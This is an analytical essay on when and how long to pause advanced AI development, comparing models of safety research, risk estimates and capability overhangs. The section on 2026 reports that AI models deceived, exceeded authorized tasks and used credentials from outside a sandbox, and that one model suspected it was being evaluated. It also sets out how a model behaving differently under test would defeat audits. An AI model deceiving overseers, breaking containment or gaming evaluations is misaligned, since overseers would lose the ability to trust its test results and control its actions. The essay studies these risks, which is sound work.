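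In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) reports Dario Amodei's argument that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This may not shorten the chain of steps that must be done in order, because an AI that runs a hundred experiments at once speeds up only the parallel work. AI systems can also speed up capability research. If the date of the transition depends on how fast developers can build the dangerous system, the transition then comes sooner, and safety researchers may gain nothing. If governments have instead agreed on a date, faster AI researchers can complete more steps in the same number of years.

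The objection makes any estimate in human research years unreliable. But the bottleneck remains, because someone still has to trust the AI researchers' work. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could check it, as the previous section described.

### Which work has to start early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when a given amount of work does the most good. He began with a reason for working late, which he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early researchers may choose the wrong danger or approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

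Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Discovering that a field is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organization benefit all the years of work that follow. Recruiting people can have an even larger effect. Ord suggested that one early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He recommended doing more of this early work for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until after that. At the time, surveyed experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

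Of these considerations, he was least certain of serial depth, his term for a long succession of stages. It is a reason to start some of the research before the final year, but he did not know how early the work must begin. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

Ord's uncertainty matters for the risk-reduction curve. If the necessary chain of research takes two years, a society can spend most of a long delay building capacity and still finish in time. If it takes 25 years, researchers must begin when they know least about which problems matter. Early research may then be worth doing even if it is only a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, because the later research would not be finished by the transition. Researchers would do well to find out which problems have long chains before choosing a schedule. Ord allowed for this kind of early research,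 which helps people decide where to work.

### When the whole benefit comes at the end

An extreme case of a serial bottleneck is a problem whose partial solutions give no protection. Suppose the risk of the transition stays at 20 percent until researchers finish their work after T years and then drops to 1 percent. Crossing today gives an 80 percent chance of a good outcome. Waiting for the solution gives 0.99 × e^(−hT), where h is the background hazard, so waiting is better only if

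T < ln(0.99/0.80)/h.

The limit is about 213 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 8.5 years at 2.5 percent, the rate Bostrom uses for people now alive.

| Years until the work is done | Overall chance if h is 0.1% | Overall chance if h is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 77.1% |
| 25 | 96.6% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 28.4% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 81.1% | 0.7% |

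The best date for the transition is either today or exactly year T. Each year before T adds danger without making the transition safer, and waiting past T brings no further benefit. A society that plans to wait 30 years but gives up after 29 has faced 29 years of danger without making the transition any safer. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, its chance of success, judged from the start, is 77.7 percent, compared with 96.1 percent if it had waited one more year.

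Hiring matters most when T is near the limit. In the twenty-year program from the start of this section, with a hazard of 2.5 percent, waiting for one team to finish gives a 60 percent chance of success, so the society should cross today. Five teams finish in eight years and raise the chance to 81 percent, just enough to make waiting better. With unlimited staff, the work takes five years and the chance is 87 percent. If the serial steps alone took nine years, no budget could make waiting worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, one team already has a 97 percent chance, and unlimited staff would add only 1.5 percentage points.

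### When nobody knows how long the work will take

A society rarely knows T in advance. Suppose instead that the breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year, given that it has not come yet, and that the average wait is M years. A society that crosses as soon as researchers solve the problem has an overall chance of success of 0.99/(1 + hM). This is better than crossing today if

M < (0.99/0.80 − 1)/h,

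which is about 238 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent and 9.5 years at 2.5 percent. The limits are slightly longer than for a known date because an early breakthrough helps more than an equally late one hurts.

The best plan is now either to cross today or to wait until the problem is solved, and setting a fixed date is never better. After ten years without a breakthrough, the society faces the same prospects as on the first day, so if waiting was right then, it still is. Suppose the average wait is 25 years and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting until the problem is solved gives a 96.6 percent chance of success. If the society commits to crossing after thirty years even without a solution, its chance drops to 91.7 percent.

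A deadline can make sense if the society also doubts that a solution exists. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is soluble, and that if it is, solving it takes ten years on average. Each year without success makes it less likely that the problem is soluble. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the society should give up and cross after about 31 years without success, when that chance has fallen to about 4 percent.

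Visible milestones also change the decision. Suppose the solution consists of several successive steps, each taking five years on average, and the hazard is 2.5 percent. Crossing at once carries a 20 percent risk whether two steps remain or one. With two steps left, waiting gives a 78 percent chance of success, so crossing at once is slightly better. With one step left, waiting gives 88 percent and becomes the better choice. The curve doesn't show this progress, so the society has to track the research itself.

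### A minimum learning time for an AI company

Gan calculates how quickly a leading AI company could learn enough to meet a safety limit if it put all its computing into safety research. In his model, the company divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. Regulators cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe. They also set a deadline for each advance in AI so that a rival cannot take the lead.

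The calculation starts from the most capable AI model the company will build in the period. Without any safety knowledge, just operating that model would carry a hazard about 57 times the cap. Gan defines units of safety knowledge so that each additional ln 2 units, or about 0.69, halves the hazard of every later AI model. Cutting the hazard 57-fold therefore takes about 4.05 units, or 5.8 halvings.

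The company normally spends 5 percent of its computing on safety research and gains about 0.086 units of knowledge a month. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, since the company also learns from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing that goes to safety. Devoting all computing to safety makes that share twenty times as large, but multiplies learning by only

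0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74.

The company then gains at most 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months. At its normal rate it would need 47 months.

The safety research would take at least 17.2 months, whatever the order of the work. A real schedule would take longer, because a company that uses all its computing for safety has none left to develop the AI model. Gan's scenario allows 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, the minimum would exceed 30 months and no plan could satisfy both the cap and the deadline.

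Gan stresses that his inputs are judgments, "not estimates". He takes most of them from the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a system of safety checks. To get a monthly rate of learning, he adds his own assumption that those checks are equivalent to a twelve-month pause. The square root is another illustrative choice, and the result depends heavily on it. The minimum would fall to about four and a half months if the part of learning that uses computing grew in direct proportion to its share, and would be 47 months if extra computing did not help at all.

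The model also ties learning to the share of computing rather than the amount, so a company that bought twice as many chips would learn no faster. This resembles a serial bottleneck, but Gan assumes it rather than deriving it from evidence about research. Soares's 25 years is about 17 times as long as Gan's 17 months. In the late-drop example, waiting 17 months would be worthwhile at either hazard, but waiting 25 years would be worthwhile only at the 0.1 percent hazard.

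## Does safety work go faster once the dangerous system exists?

Gan's minimum learning time is based on the assumption that a company learns the same amount from a month of safety research whichever AI model it studies. Bostrom assumes instead that researchers learn fastest just after building the decisive system, because they can then examine it directly. If he is right, a year of preparation removes more risk just after the system is built than before, and a society should do most of its waiting after building it.

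### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom's multiphase model splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI that they could deploy. During this phase researchers can study only weaker systems and general methods, so he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having the AGI and releasing it widely. It begins with the safety windfall, a burst of progress that comes from finally having the real system, and then slows down in stages:

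- Phase 2a lasts weeks to months, with very rapid progress. Researchers raise the system's abilities slowly, look for failures as they go and build oversight around the system itself.
- Phase 2b lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, but researchers have already made the easiest improvements.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, at about the pace of Phase 1. Having the system still helps, but the remaining problems are harder.
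- Phase 2d has no end. Progress is very slow and depends on fundamental research or new kinds of AI design.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes work that is possible only with the actual system. Without it, researchers can only guess which faults it will have. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once, including studying its internal computations. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the last stage of training as far as necessary and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or change plans if it keeps failing in the same way. Each round might take days or weeks.

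### How long should the pause be?

In Bostrom's simpler model, the launch risk that people now alive should accept depends on how fast safety work is progressing, so it rises each time progress slows. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work removes risk at a yearly rate of 90 percent during three months of Phase 2a, 50 percent during a year of Phase 2b, 10 percent during five years of Phase 2c and 2 percent from then on. The acceptable launch risk is then 1 percent in Phase 2a, 3.4 percent in 2b, 19 percent in 2c and 54 percent in 2d.

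The table gives the best pause for people now alive, who face a 2.5 percent yearly risk of death, and the best pause for humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent.

| Risk when AGI becomes available | Best pause, people now alive | Risk at launch | Best pause, humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% | 15 months | 0.3% |
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% | 5 years | 0.9% |
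| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% | 6 years | 3.3% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% | 34 years | 4.7% |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% | 57 years | 4.7% |
| 95% | 4.7 years | 19% | 66 years | 4.7% |

Several of these pauses end exactly when a phase ends. With a 20 percent initial risk, for example, people now alive should wait through all of Phase 2b because the risk stays above the acceptable level of 3.4 percent. When 2b ends, the risk is 5.6 percent and the acceptable level jumps to 19 percent, so they should launch.

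In his own calculations, Bostrom also discounts the future by 3 percent a year, assumes life after success is twice as good, and includes some aversion to risk. He too finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause only modestly. Even if the death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would not be much longer, partly because most of the safety gains come early and the future is discounted.

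But the last columns of the table show that the windfall of safety progress does not by itself justify keeping a pause short. If the aim is humanity's survival, the same windfall can justify a pause of decades, because even a slow decline in risk is worth waiting for when waiting is nearly safe. The windfall determines when waiting is most productive, but how much longer to wait depends on the hazard during the pause.

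If safety work does go faster once the system exists, even a small lead over competitors is valuable. At the same rates, a company nine months ahead could use its lead to pause and cut the risk from 20 to 8 percent. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that it is unclear which company is currently ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

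### When to speed up beforehand

Bostrom also asks what happens if a decision-maker can shorten Phase 1. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI sooner and then pause, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

Suppose the risk of launching now is 50 percent, AGI is ten years away, and safety work in Phase 1 removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. With the rates used above for Phase 2, people now alive would do best to launch after 11.25 years, at a risk of 4.9 percent, and would live another 1,015 years on average. If they could skip Phase 1, they would do best to launch after 1.25 years, at a risk of 14 percent, and would live another 1,167 years on average. The higher risk is worth accepting because about a fifth of them would otherwise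 die during the extra ten years.

Skipping Phase 1 lowers humanity's chance of survival. With the full ten years of Phase 1, the best plan ends after about 16 years and gives a 95.5 percent chance of success. Without them, the society must make up the lost progress in Phase 2d, where each year removes only 2 percent of the risk. It then waits 34 years for a 92.1 percent chance. Speeding up still makes sense for someone who gives great weight to deaths during the wait, or who thinks research before AGI achieves very little.

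The calculation also assumes that the gains from the two phases multiply. If researchers would quickly rediscover everything from Phase 1 once they had the real system, Phase 1 would be worth less. But if they need concepts from Phase 1 to understand that system, skipping it could reduce the gains from Phase 2. Nobody has tested either possibility.

Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment under intense competition. He thinks small changes in the length of the pause matter more than equally small changes in the length of Phase 1.

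### What a month's pause is worth

Gan assumes that the danger begins well before launch. His scenario covers AI's advance from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which would take 18 months at full speed. Each month of running the current AI model carries a risk of catastrophe (a state hazard), and so does each gain in ability (a step hazard). Safety knowledge lowers both risks by the same proportion, for the current model and all later ones.

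During a pause in development the step hazard stops, but the state hazard continues. If research adds *m* units of knowledge a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model, a short pause lowers total hazard by

*mA* − *w*

for each month it lasts. The first term is the new knowledge multiplied by the danger it will reduce. The second is the danger of running the current model for another month.

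A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. If a company moves its computing from capability research to safety during the pause, it gains about 0.186 units of knowledge a month. At the start, the current model is not very dangerous and *w* is only 0.0024, so a month's pause is worth 0.186 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.255. By month 15, three quarters of the hazard still lies ahead, so *A*, the remaining hazard, is 1.04. But *w* has risen to about 0.05, which reduces the value of a month's pause to 0.14. After month 16.7 the value is negative, and pausing makes catastrophe more likely.

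The effect of a twelve-month pause depends heavily on when it starts. Gan calculates that a pause at the very beginning cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start lowers it further. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas.

| Start of a 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 9 | 23% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 16 | 63% |

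Pausing early is best even though most of the danger comes in the last three months. In this scenario, knowledge gained from the first model protects people just as well against the last one, so the company loses nothing by learning it early, and the knowledge also protects people during the months in between.

Gan then relaxes this assumption in two ways. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to start the pause is still month 0. If half of any early knowledge loses its value by the end, the best time moves to month 2.1, but this improves the result by only 0.03 percentage points. The best time moves substantially, to month 9.2, only when both happen together. A pause that starts then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for one that starts at month 0.

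A company that doesn't know which case holds has reason to pause early. If it pauses at the start when month 9.2 would have been best, the risk is 3 points higher than necessary. If it waits until month 9 when month 0 would have been best, the risk is about 8 points higher.

A legal cap on the hazard in any single month can change this advice. Suppose the cap is 0.15, research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades. A twelve-month pause keeps the company within the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause starts earlier, too little of the knowledge survives to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the cap.

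Companies can also do more safety research without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing from customers to safety research while capability research continues on schedule. In the same scenario, this cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. He again finds that the company should concentrate this research early unless the research quickly becomes more productive.

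### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ mainly in when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's model, developers can build an AGI and study it for years without any risk from the AGI itself, because all the danger comes at launch. In Gan's model, the danger comes from building and running the system, and by the time the most capable system exists, there is little left to protect.

Gan's formula can describe both cases. If all the danger comes at launch, *A* stays the same until launch and *w* is zero, so the best time to pause is when *m*, the rate of learning, is highest. On Bostrom's account, that is just after the system arrives. If running the system is dangerous, *w* rises as the system becomes more capable, and the danger of waiting for the windfall may outweigh its benefit.

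The answer therefore depends largely on how safely developers can contain the system. With the illustrative rates and a 20 percent initial risk, a society that cares about survival should accept up to a 4.8 percent monthly chance of catastrophe to study the system at the start of Phase 2a. The limit falls to 0.7 percent by the start of Phase 2b and 0.05 percent by the start of Phase 2c. Studying the real system for a few weeks could be worthwhile even if it is risky, but studying it for several years would require almost perfect containment.

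In Gan's scenario, the final model's state hazard is about 0.6 a month, far above these limits. But that figure is for a system that a company runs for customers and uses in its own research. A closely guarded system with no access to the outside world might be much less dangerous, and Gan doesn't model the two separately.

The models also treat the harm from waiting differently. Bostrom weighs deaths during the wait against the risk at launch, which helps explain why he would often shorten the years before AGI. Gan counts customers' longer wait for better AI models as a loss, but he reports it separately from the risk and ranks pause dates only by the chance of catastrophe.

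The disagreement about timing is smaller than it appears. Gan's month 0 is when AI has already automated software engineering, which is probably late in Bostrom's Phase 1. Even an early pause in Gan's scenario would give researchers a very capable system to study. Gan does not compare this early pause with one years before it, when researchers would have only much weaker systems.

### Expert estimates of the slope

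Gan started from risks of an irreversible AI takeover of 75 and 40 percent. Both figures come from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways for the United States to slow AI development on its own. The lower figure assumes that outside assessors limit each company's risk and that the United States stays ahead of China. The group expects that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

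The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. The numbers are also only roughly consistent. The group converts the 40 percent into about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, but at that rate the total would reach 40 percent in about 17 months, slightly less than the full-speed period of 18. A slower schedule would need a lower monthly average to keep the total at 40 percent. Gan's 15 percent does not independently support the example, because he derived his rate of learning from the example.

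The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan's result that early time is worth more. It argues that slowing down late is more valuable, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It therefore criticizes rules that hold the share of computing for capability research constant, since most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak.

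In Gan's scenario the danger is also concentrated at the end, yet an early pause is still best, so greater danger late in the process is not in itself a reason to pause then. The argument for a late pause depends on better AI systems making research much more productive and on early lessons losing their value. The group also recognizes practical reasons to slow down earlier, since governments that plan to wait may never act and competitors can steal or copy less from a company with weaker models. It is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when AI automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

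The *AI 2040* scenario proposes a ten-year delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list rather than a prediction. The ten-year delay is therefore a policy target, and proposing it doesn't show how much risk it would remove.

Readers who discussed the announcement disagreed about whether ten years would be enough. One put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if AI companies keep working in anything like the way they do now, even under close supervision. On that view, more time would barely reduce the risk unless someone changes the research itself. Others preferred a delay of more than 25 years, and one of them thought the extra time should go to enhancing human intelligence. AI Futures Project members replied that a delay that long was a serious proposal and might be better than their own.

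Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates takeover risk under different amounts of political will and preparation. He puts the risk at 7 percent if strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In the intermediate scenarios, the US government secures one to three years, or a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months.

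Besides more time, the safer plan includes far more safety research, international cooperation and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities. If time alone explained the difference in risk, these figures would imply that preparation removes about 21 percent of the remaining risk each year for ten years. Ten years without the other measures would probably achieve much less. The AI Futures Project's example implies a faster decline, 47 percent in about a year. That would fit diminishing returns, but the two sets of estimates assume different policies, so they cannot be treated as points on one curve.

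Taken at face value, the estimates would justify a long delay even for people who care only about those now alive. With a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, a person who waits through ten years of preparation for a launch with a 7 percent risk has a 72 percent chance of surviving to see a successful transition. Launching now, at a 75 percent risk, gives that person a 25 percent chance. The advice to move quickly therefore depends on the starting risk being lower or on preparation reducing it less.

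Other experts give much lower estimates of the risk. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and research worked as well as in his scenario, the same early twelve-month pause would lower it to about 3 percent. The pause would still remove most of the risk, but the reduction would be 22 percentage points instead of 60.

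All of these figures are informed people's judgments about an event that has never happened, so there are no past cases to show whether those people are well calibrated. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both start from 75 percent, but their agreement adds little evidence because they analyze similar plans and may rely on the same arguments.

### What AI systems showed in 2026

OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of the finished model showed that it fell short of the company's alignment standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

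This fits part of Bostrom's account. OpenAI found faults in a finished system that it had failed to prevent during development, and it changed its decision because of the results. The short gap before the next release would also fit rapid progress in Phase 2a, but these events do not show whether OpenAI repaired the faults, trained a different model or benefited from work already under way. They show that a company can learn something useful from the real system within weeks, but not how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

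Anthropic's tests measured an improvement between two of its models. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment meant to contain an AI system), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

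The evidence on automated safety research is weaker. Bostrom expects AI systems to help study themselves during the windfall, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Evidence on AI research in general is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress by October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But The News International reported in late November that the laboratory's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

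A clear speed-up in AI research would not show that safety research had sped up as much. A company can judge an AI researcher's capability work by checking whether the new model performs better. It is harder to check whether the model would behave well in a situation that no test has reproduced.

### Do measured risk and true risk fall together?

The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is good evidence that Anthropic's newer model behaves better in that test. It would be equally good evidence about the model's behavior elsewhere if the model acted the same whether or not it suspected a test. The UK finding makes that harder to assume, although a model can consider that it may be under test without behaving differently as a result.

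The two figures come from different tests and cannot simply be combined, but a hypothetical case shows how a low failure rate could mislead. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of trials and behaves perfectly in those trials. Its overall failure rate could be only 3.1 percent even if it misbehaved in more than three quarters of the rest. If it rarely suspected a test in real use, it could misbehave far more often there than it did in testing. Testers could look for this by comparing trials in which the model suspected a test with trials in which it did not, but they would have few of the latter.

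Bostrom includes tests in a more elaborate version of his model. When AGI becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system's chance of failing equals its true risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch quickly after good results and keep working after bad ones. The tests help identify very risky systems but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

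Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system would behave differently when tested. If it would behave the same way, a single pass at the start lowers the average risk from 50 to 20 percent. If it would hide half of its failures, a pass lowers the average only to 40 percent. If it would hide all of them, the average stays at 50 percent however many tests the system passes. Measured risk could then fall rapidly during the windfall while the true risk stayed the same.

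Repairing a model until it passes its audits also leaves a risk from faults the audits miss, even during the period when visible progress is fastest. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a safe model and audits catch 90 percent of the unsafe ones. A company that keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with an unsafe model 9 percent of the time. If the audits catch only half of the unsafe models, the figure is 33 percent. More attempts do not lower either figure unless developers learn to make safe models more often or find an audit that catches different faults.

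Risk can also rise while safety methods improve, because the systems become more capable. In Gan's full-speed scenario, safety research removes almost four fifths of the hazard that the final model would otherwise have, but the hazard still rises about 250-fold in 18 months, from 0.0047 to 1.2 a month. A newer model that fails less often therefore poses less total risk only if each failure has not become correspondingly more dangerous. During a pause, developers stop making the system more capable, so any real improvement in safety lowers the risk.

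## Can waiting make the later transition more dangerous?

During a pause, developers stop making their systems more capable, but other people may go on designing faster chips, finding better training methods, collecting data and raising money. These unused inputs create a capability overhang, a gap between existing systems and those developers could quickly build if allowed. When the pause ends, developers may rush to close the gap. Part of the risk p(t) then grows with waiting, and this increase could outweigh the gains from preparation.

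Technologies can spread very fast when their ingredients already exist. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because homes and offices already had computers, many of them with modems.

An overhang can raise the risk by making later progress faster, which leaves people less time to notice a fault in one system before they build the next. Faster progress also gives them less experience with intermediate systems, which are capable enough for researchers to learn something from them about the decisive system but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by a sudden jump. Both paths reach the same level on the same date,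 but on the second path nobody works with the systems in between.

Spare hardware also affects how many copies of a system can run. A reader of the AI Impacts article estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. On those figures, the chips that trained the model could run 1,250 copies of it. Many copies could run even without a pause, but a pause that left a larger stock of chips would allow more on the first day.

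### When does speed itself add risk?

Faster progress makes each year more dangerous but also means fewer dangerous years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out which effect is larger. Suppose technology has to advance a distance D, and people advance it by v units a year. If the yearly hazard is cv^ζ, where c is a constant and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to pace, then crossing the distance takes D/v years and the total hazard is

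cv^ζ × D/v = cDv^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, the risk depends only on the distance, regardless of pace, as in the earlier example of a series of experiments that each carry a fixed risk. Catching up after a pause then adds no danger of this kind. If ζ is above 1, the hazard rises more than proportionally with pace, so a rush is more dangerous than steady progress over the same distance. If ζ is below 1, a rush is safer.

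Suppose an advance would normally take ten years and carry a total hazard of 0.1, but after a pause developers complete it in two years.

| Exponent ζ | Chance of catastrophe at the normal pace | Chance at five times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 9.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 39% |

The exponent depends partly on whether safeguards can be shared. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against many biological experiments at once. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be used separately in every laboratory. If a fixed number of inspectors has to check every new AI system, doubling the number of systems halves the time they have for each, which would push ζ above 1. In a passage that 2PM quotes, the 2025 version of the paper says more generally that faster growth raises transition risk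 if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each additional simultaneous experiment adds more danger than the one before.

A government that responds to faster progress with stricter rules can change the result. In the 2024 model, society can give up consumption to lower the hazard. Suppose that giving up half of consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter, and that people have a typical degree of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2). Once society has started making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless ζ is above 3. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates how easily one safeguard can cover many experiments, and they assume that the government always chooses the best policy. This assumption is least convincing just after a pause has collapsed, when the government may have lost the will and the power to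 restrict anything.

### Two curves with an overhang

An overhang can create a best date even when waiting is otherwise free. Suppose there is no background hazard, preparation lowers a 20 percent risk by a tenth a year, as in the base case, and an overhang adds 0.2 percentage points a year:

p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t) + 0.002t.

The risk stops falling when preparation removes risk only as fast as the overhang adds it, which happens when 0.02e^(−0.1t) = 0.002. The risk is therefore lowest after 10 × ln 10, or about 23, years, when it is 6.6 percent. After a century, it is back at 20 percent. Without the overhang, waiting longer would always lower the risk, so the society would have no reason to stop.

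The best date depends on how quickly the overhang grows. If the overhang added one percentage point of risk a year, the best wait would be about seven years, and the risk would still be 17 percent. At two points a year or more, the society should cross at once. With the original overhang, adding a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year moves the best date from year 23 to about year 19.

An overhang could also build up quickly and then level off:

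p(t) = 0.2e^(−0.1t) + 0.1(1 − e^(−0.5t)).

In this case it eventually adds ten percentage points, and more than half of the increase comes in the first two years.

| Years waited | Risk with a steady overhang | Risk with a fast overhang that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| 30 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
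| 60 | 12.0% | 10.0% |

With the fast overhang, the risk peaks at about 23 percent after a little over two years and falls below its starting level only after about six and a half years. A pause of one to six years is therefore riskier than no pause, while a pause of twenty years is much safer. Under the local test from Binder's model, the society would cross on the first day.

A society facing this curve has to consider how likely it is to sustain its pause. Suppose it plans to wait thirty years, but the pause might collapse after two. It should still start the pause if the chance of collapse is below about 77 percent, because it gains nine percentage points if the pause lasts and loses fewer than three if it collapses. A background hazard makes waiting less attractive, and waiting is then worthwhile only if that hazard is below about 0.45 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent without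 the overhang.

### How large could the overhang become?

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached without it. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a three-year pause delays progress by three years and no overhang forms. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two. The outcome depends partly on how well developers could use a sudden increase in computing. They learn from each training run, so a run with ten times as much computing goes better if they have already done a smaller one.

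Estimates of how much the inputs would build up during a pause vary enormously. Opponents of a pause have pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing power after a three-year pause and 16 times as much after ten years. Better algorithms could add much more. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses a rate at which the calculations needed for a given ability fall to a third each year, which would add a factor of 27 over three years. If developers also doubled their spending every year, the largest training run after a three-year pause could have about 500 times the effective computing power of the largest one before it. One participant in the online debate put the figure at 32,000 by assuming that chips and algorithms each improve fourfold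 a year.

All of these figures depend on progress in the inputs continuing through the pause. Algorithms may improve more slowly when developers can't do large training runs. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or become the best choice, only at larger scales, though it doesn't estimate how many. It also doubts that a company barred from larger runs would make up for this by moving staff to algorithms. If algorithms improved at half their usual rate (in logarithmic terms) and spending did not grow, the factor after three years would be about 12 instead of 500.

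A pause would also reduce the money for new hardware. AI products bring in revenue, investment and talent, and all three would decline if developers could not build better models. But companies are already building much of the hardware that would come into use during a short pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a data center of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting it. Another company planned to expand a site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years. Significantly upgrading a chip factory also takes about two years.

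These lead times make the overhang that grows quickly and then levels off more plausible than the one that grows steadily. Projects already under way would still finish in the first few years of a pause, and fewer new ones would follow. How far investment fell would depend on what the pause covered. The consultancy Deloitte expects demand for computing to keep rising because people are using AI models more, even though growth in demand for training has probably slowed. A limit on the largest training runs would leave in place most of that demand and the incentive to build more chips.

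We cannot clearly infer from a computing shortage before a pause how large the overhang would be afterwards. Second Thoughts describes AI in 2026 as having moved from an overhang to a shortage. Supporters of a pause took an earlier shortage as a sign that chipmakers invest cautiously even in a boom, and would invest still less if their largest customers had to pause. Critics replied that there is a limit to how fast factories can expand and that a dominant supplier has reason to keep production low. On the critics' view, a pause would give chipmakers time to catch up with demand.

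### Do other technologies catch up after a pause?

If overhangs were common, the history of other technologies should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a clear trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then quickly returned to its old path because an important input had improved in the meantime. Most of the graphs came from a database with 135 entries on costs and production, and others came from 21 case studies of sudden advances.

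The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the prewar trend before another pause.

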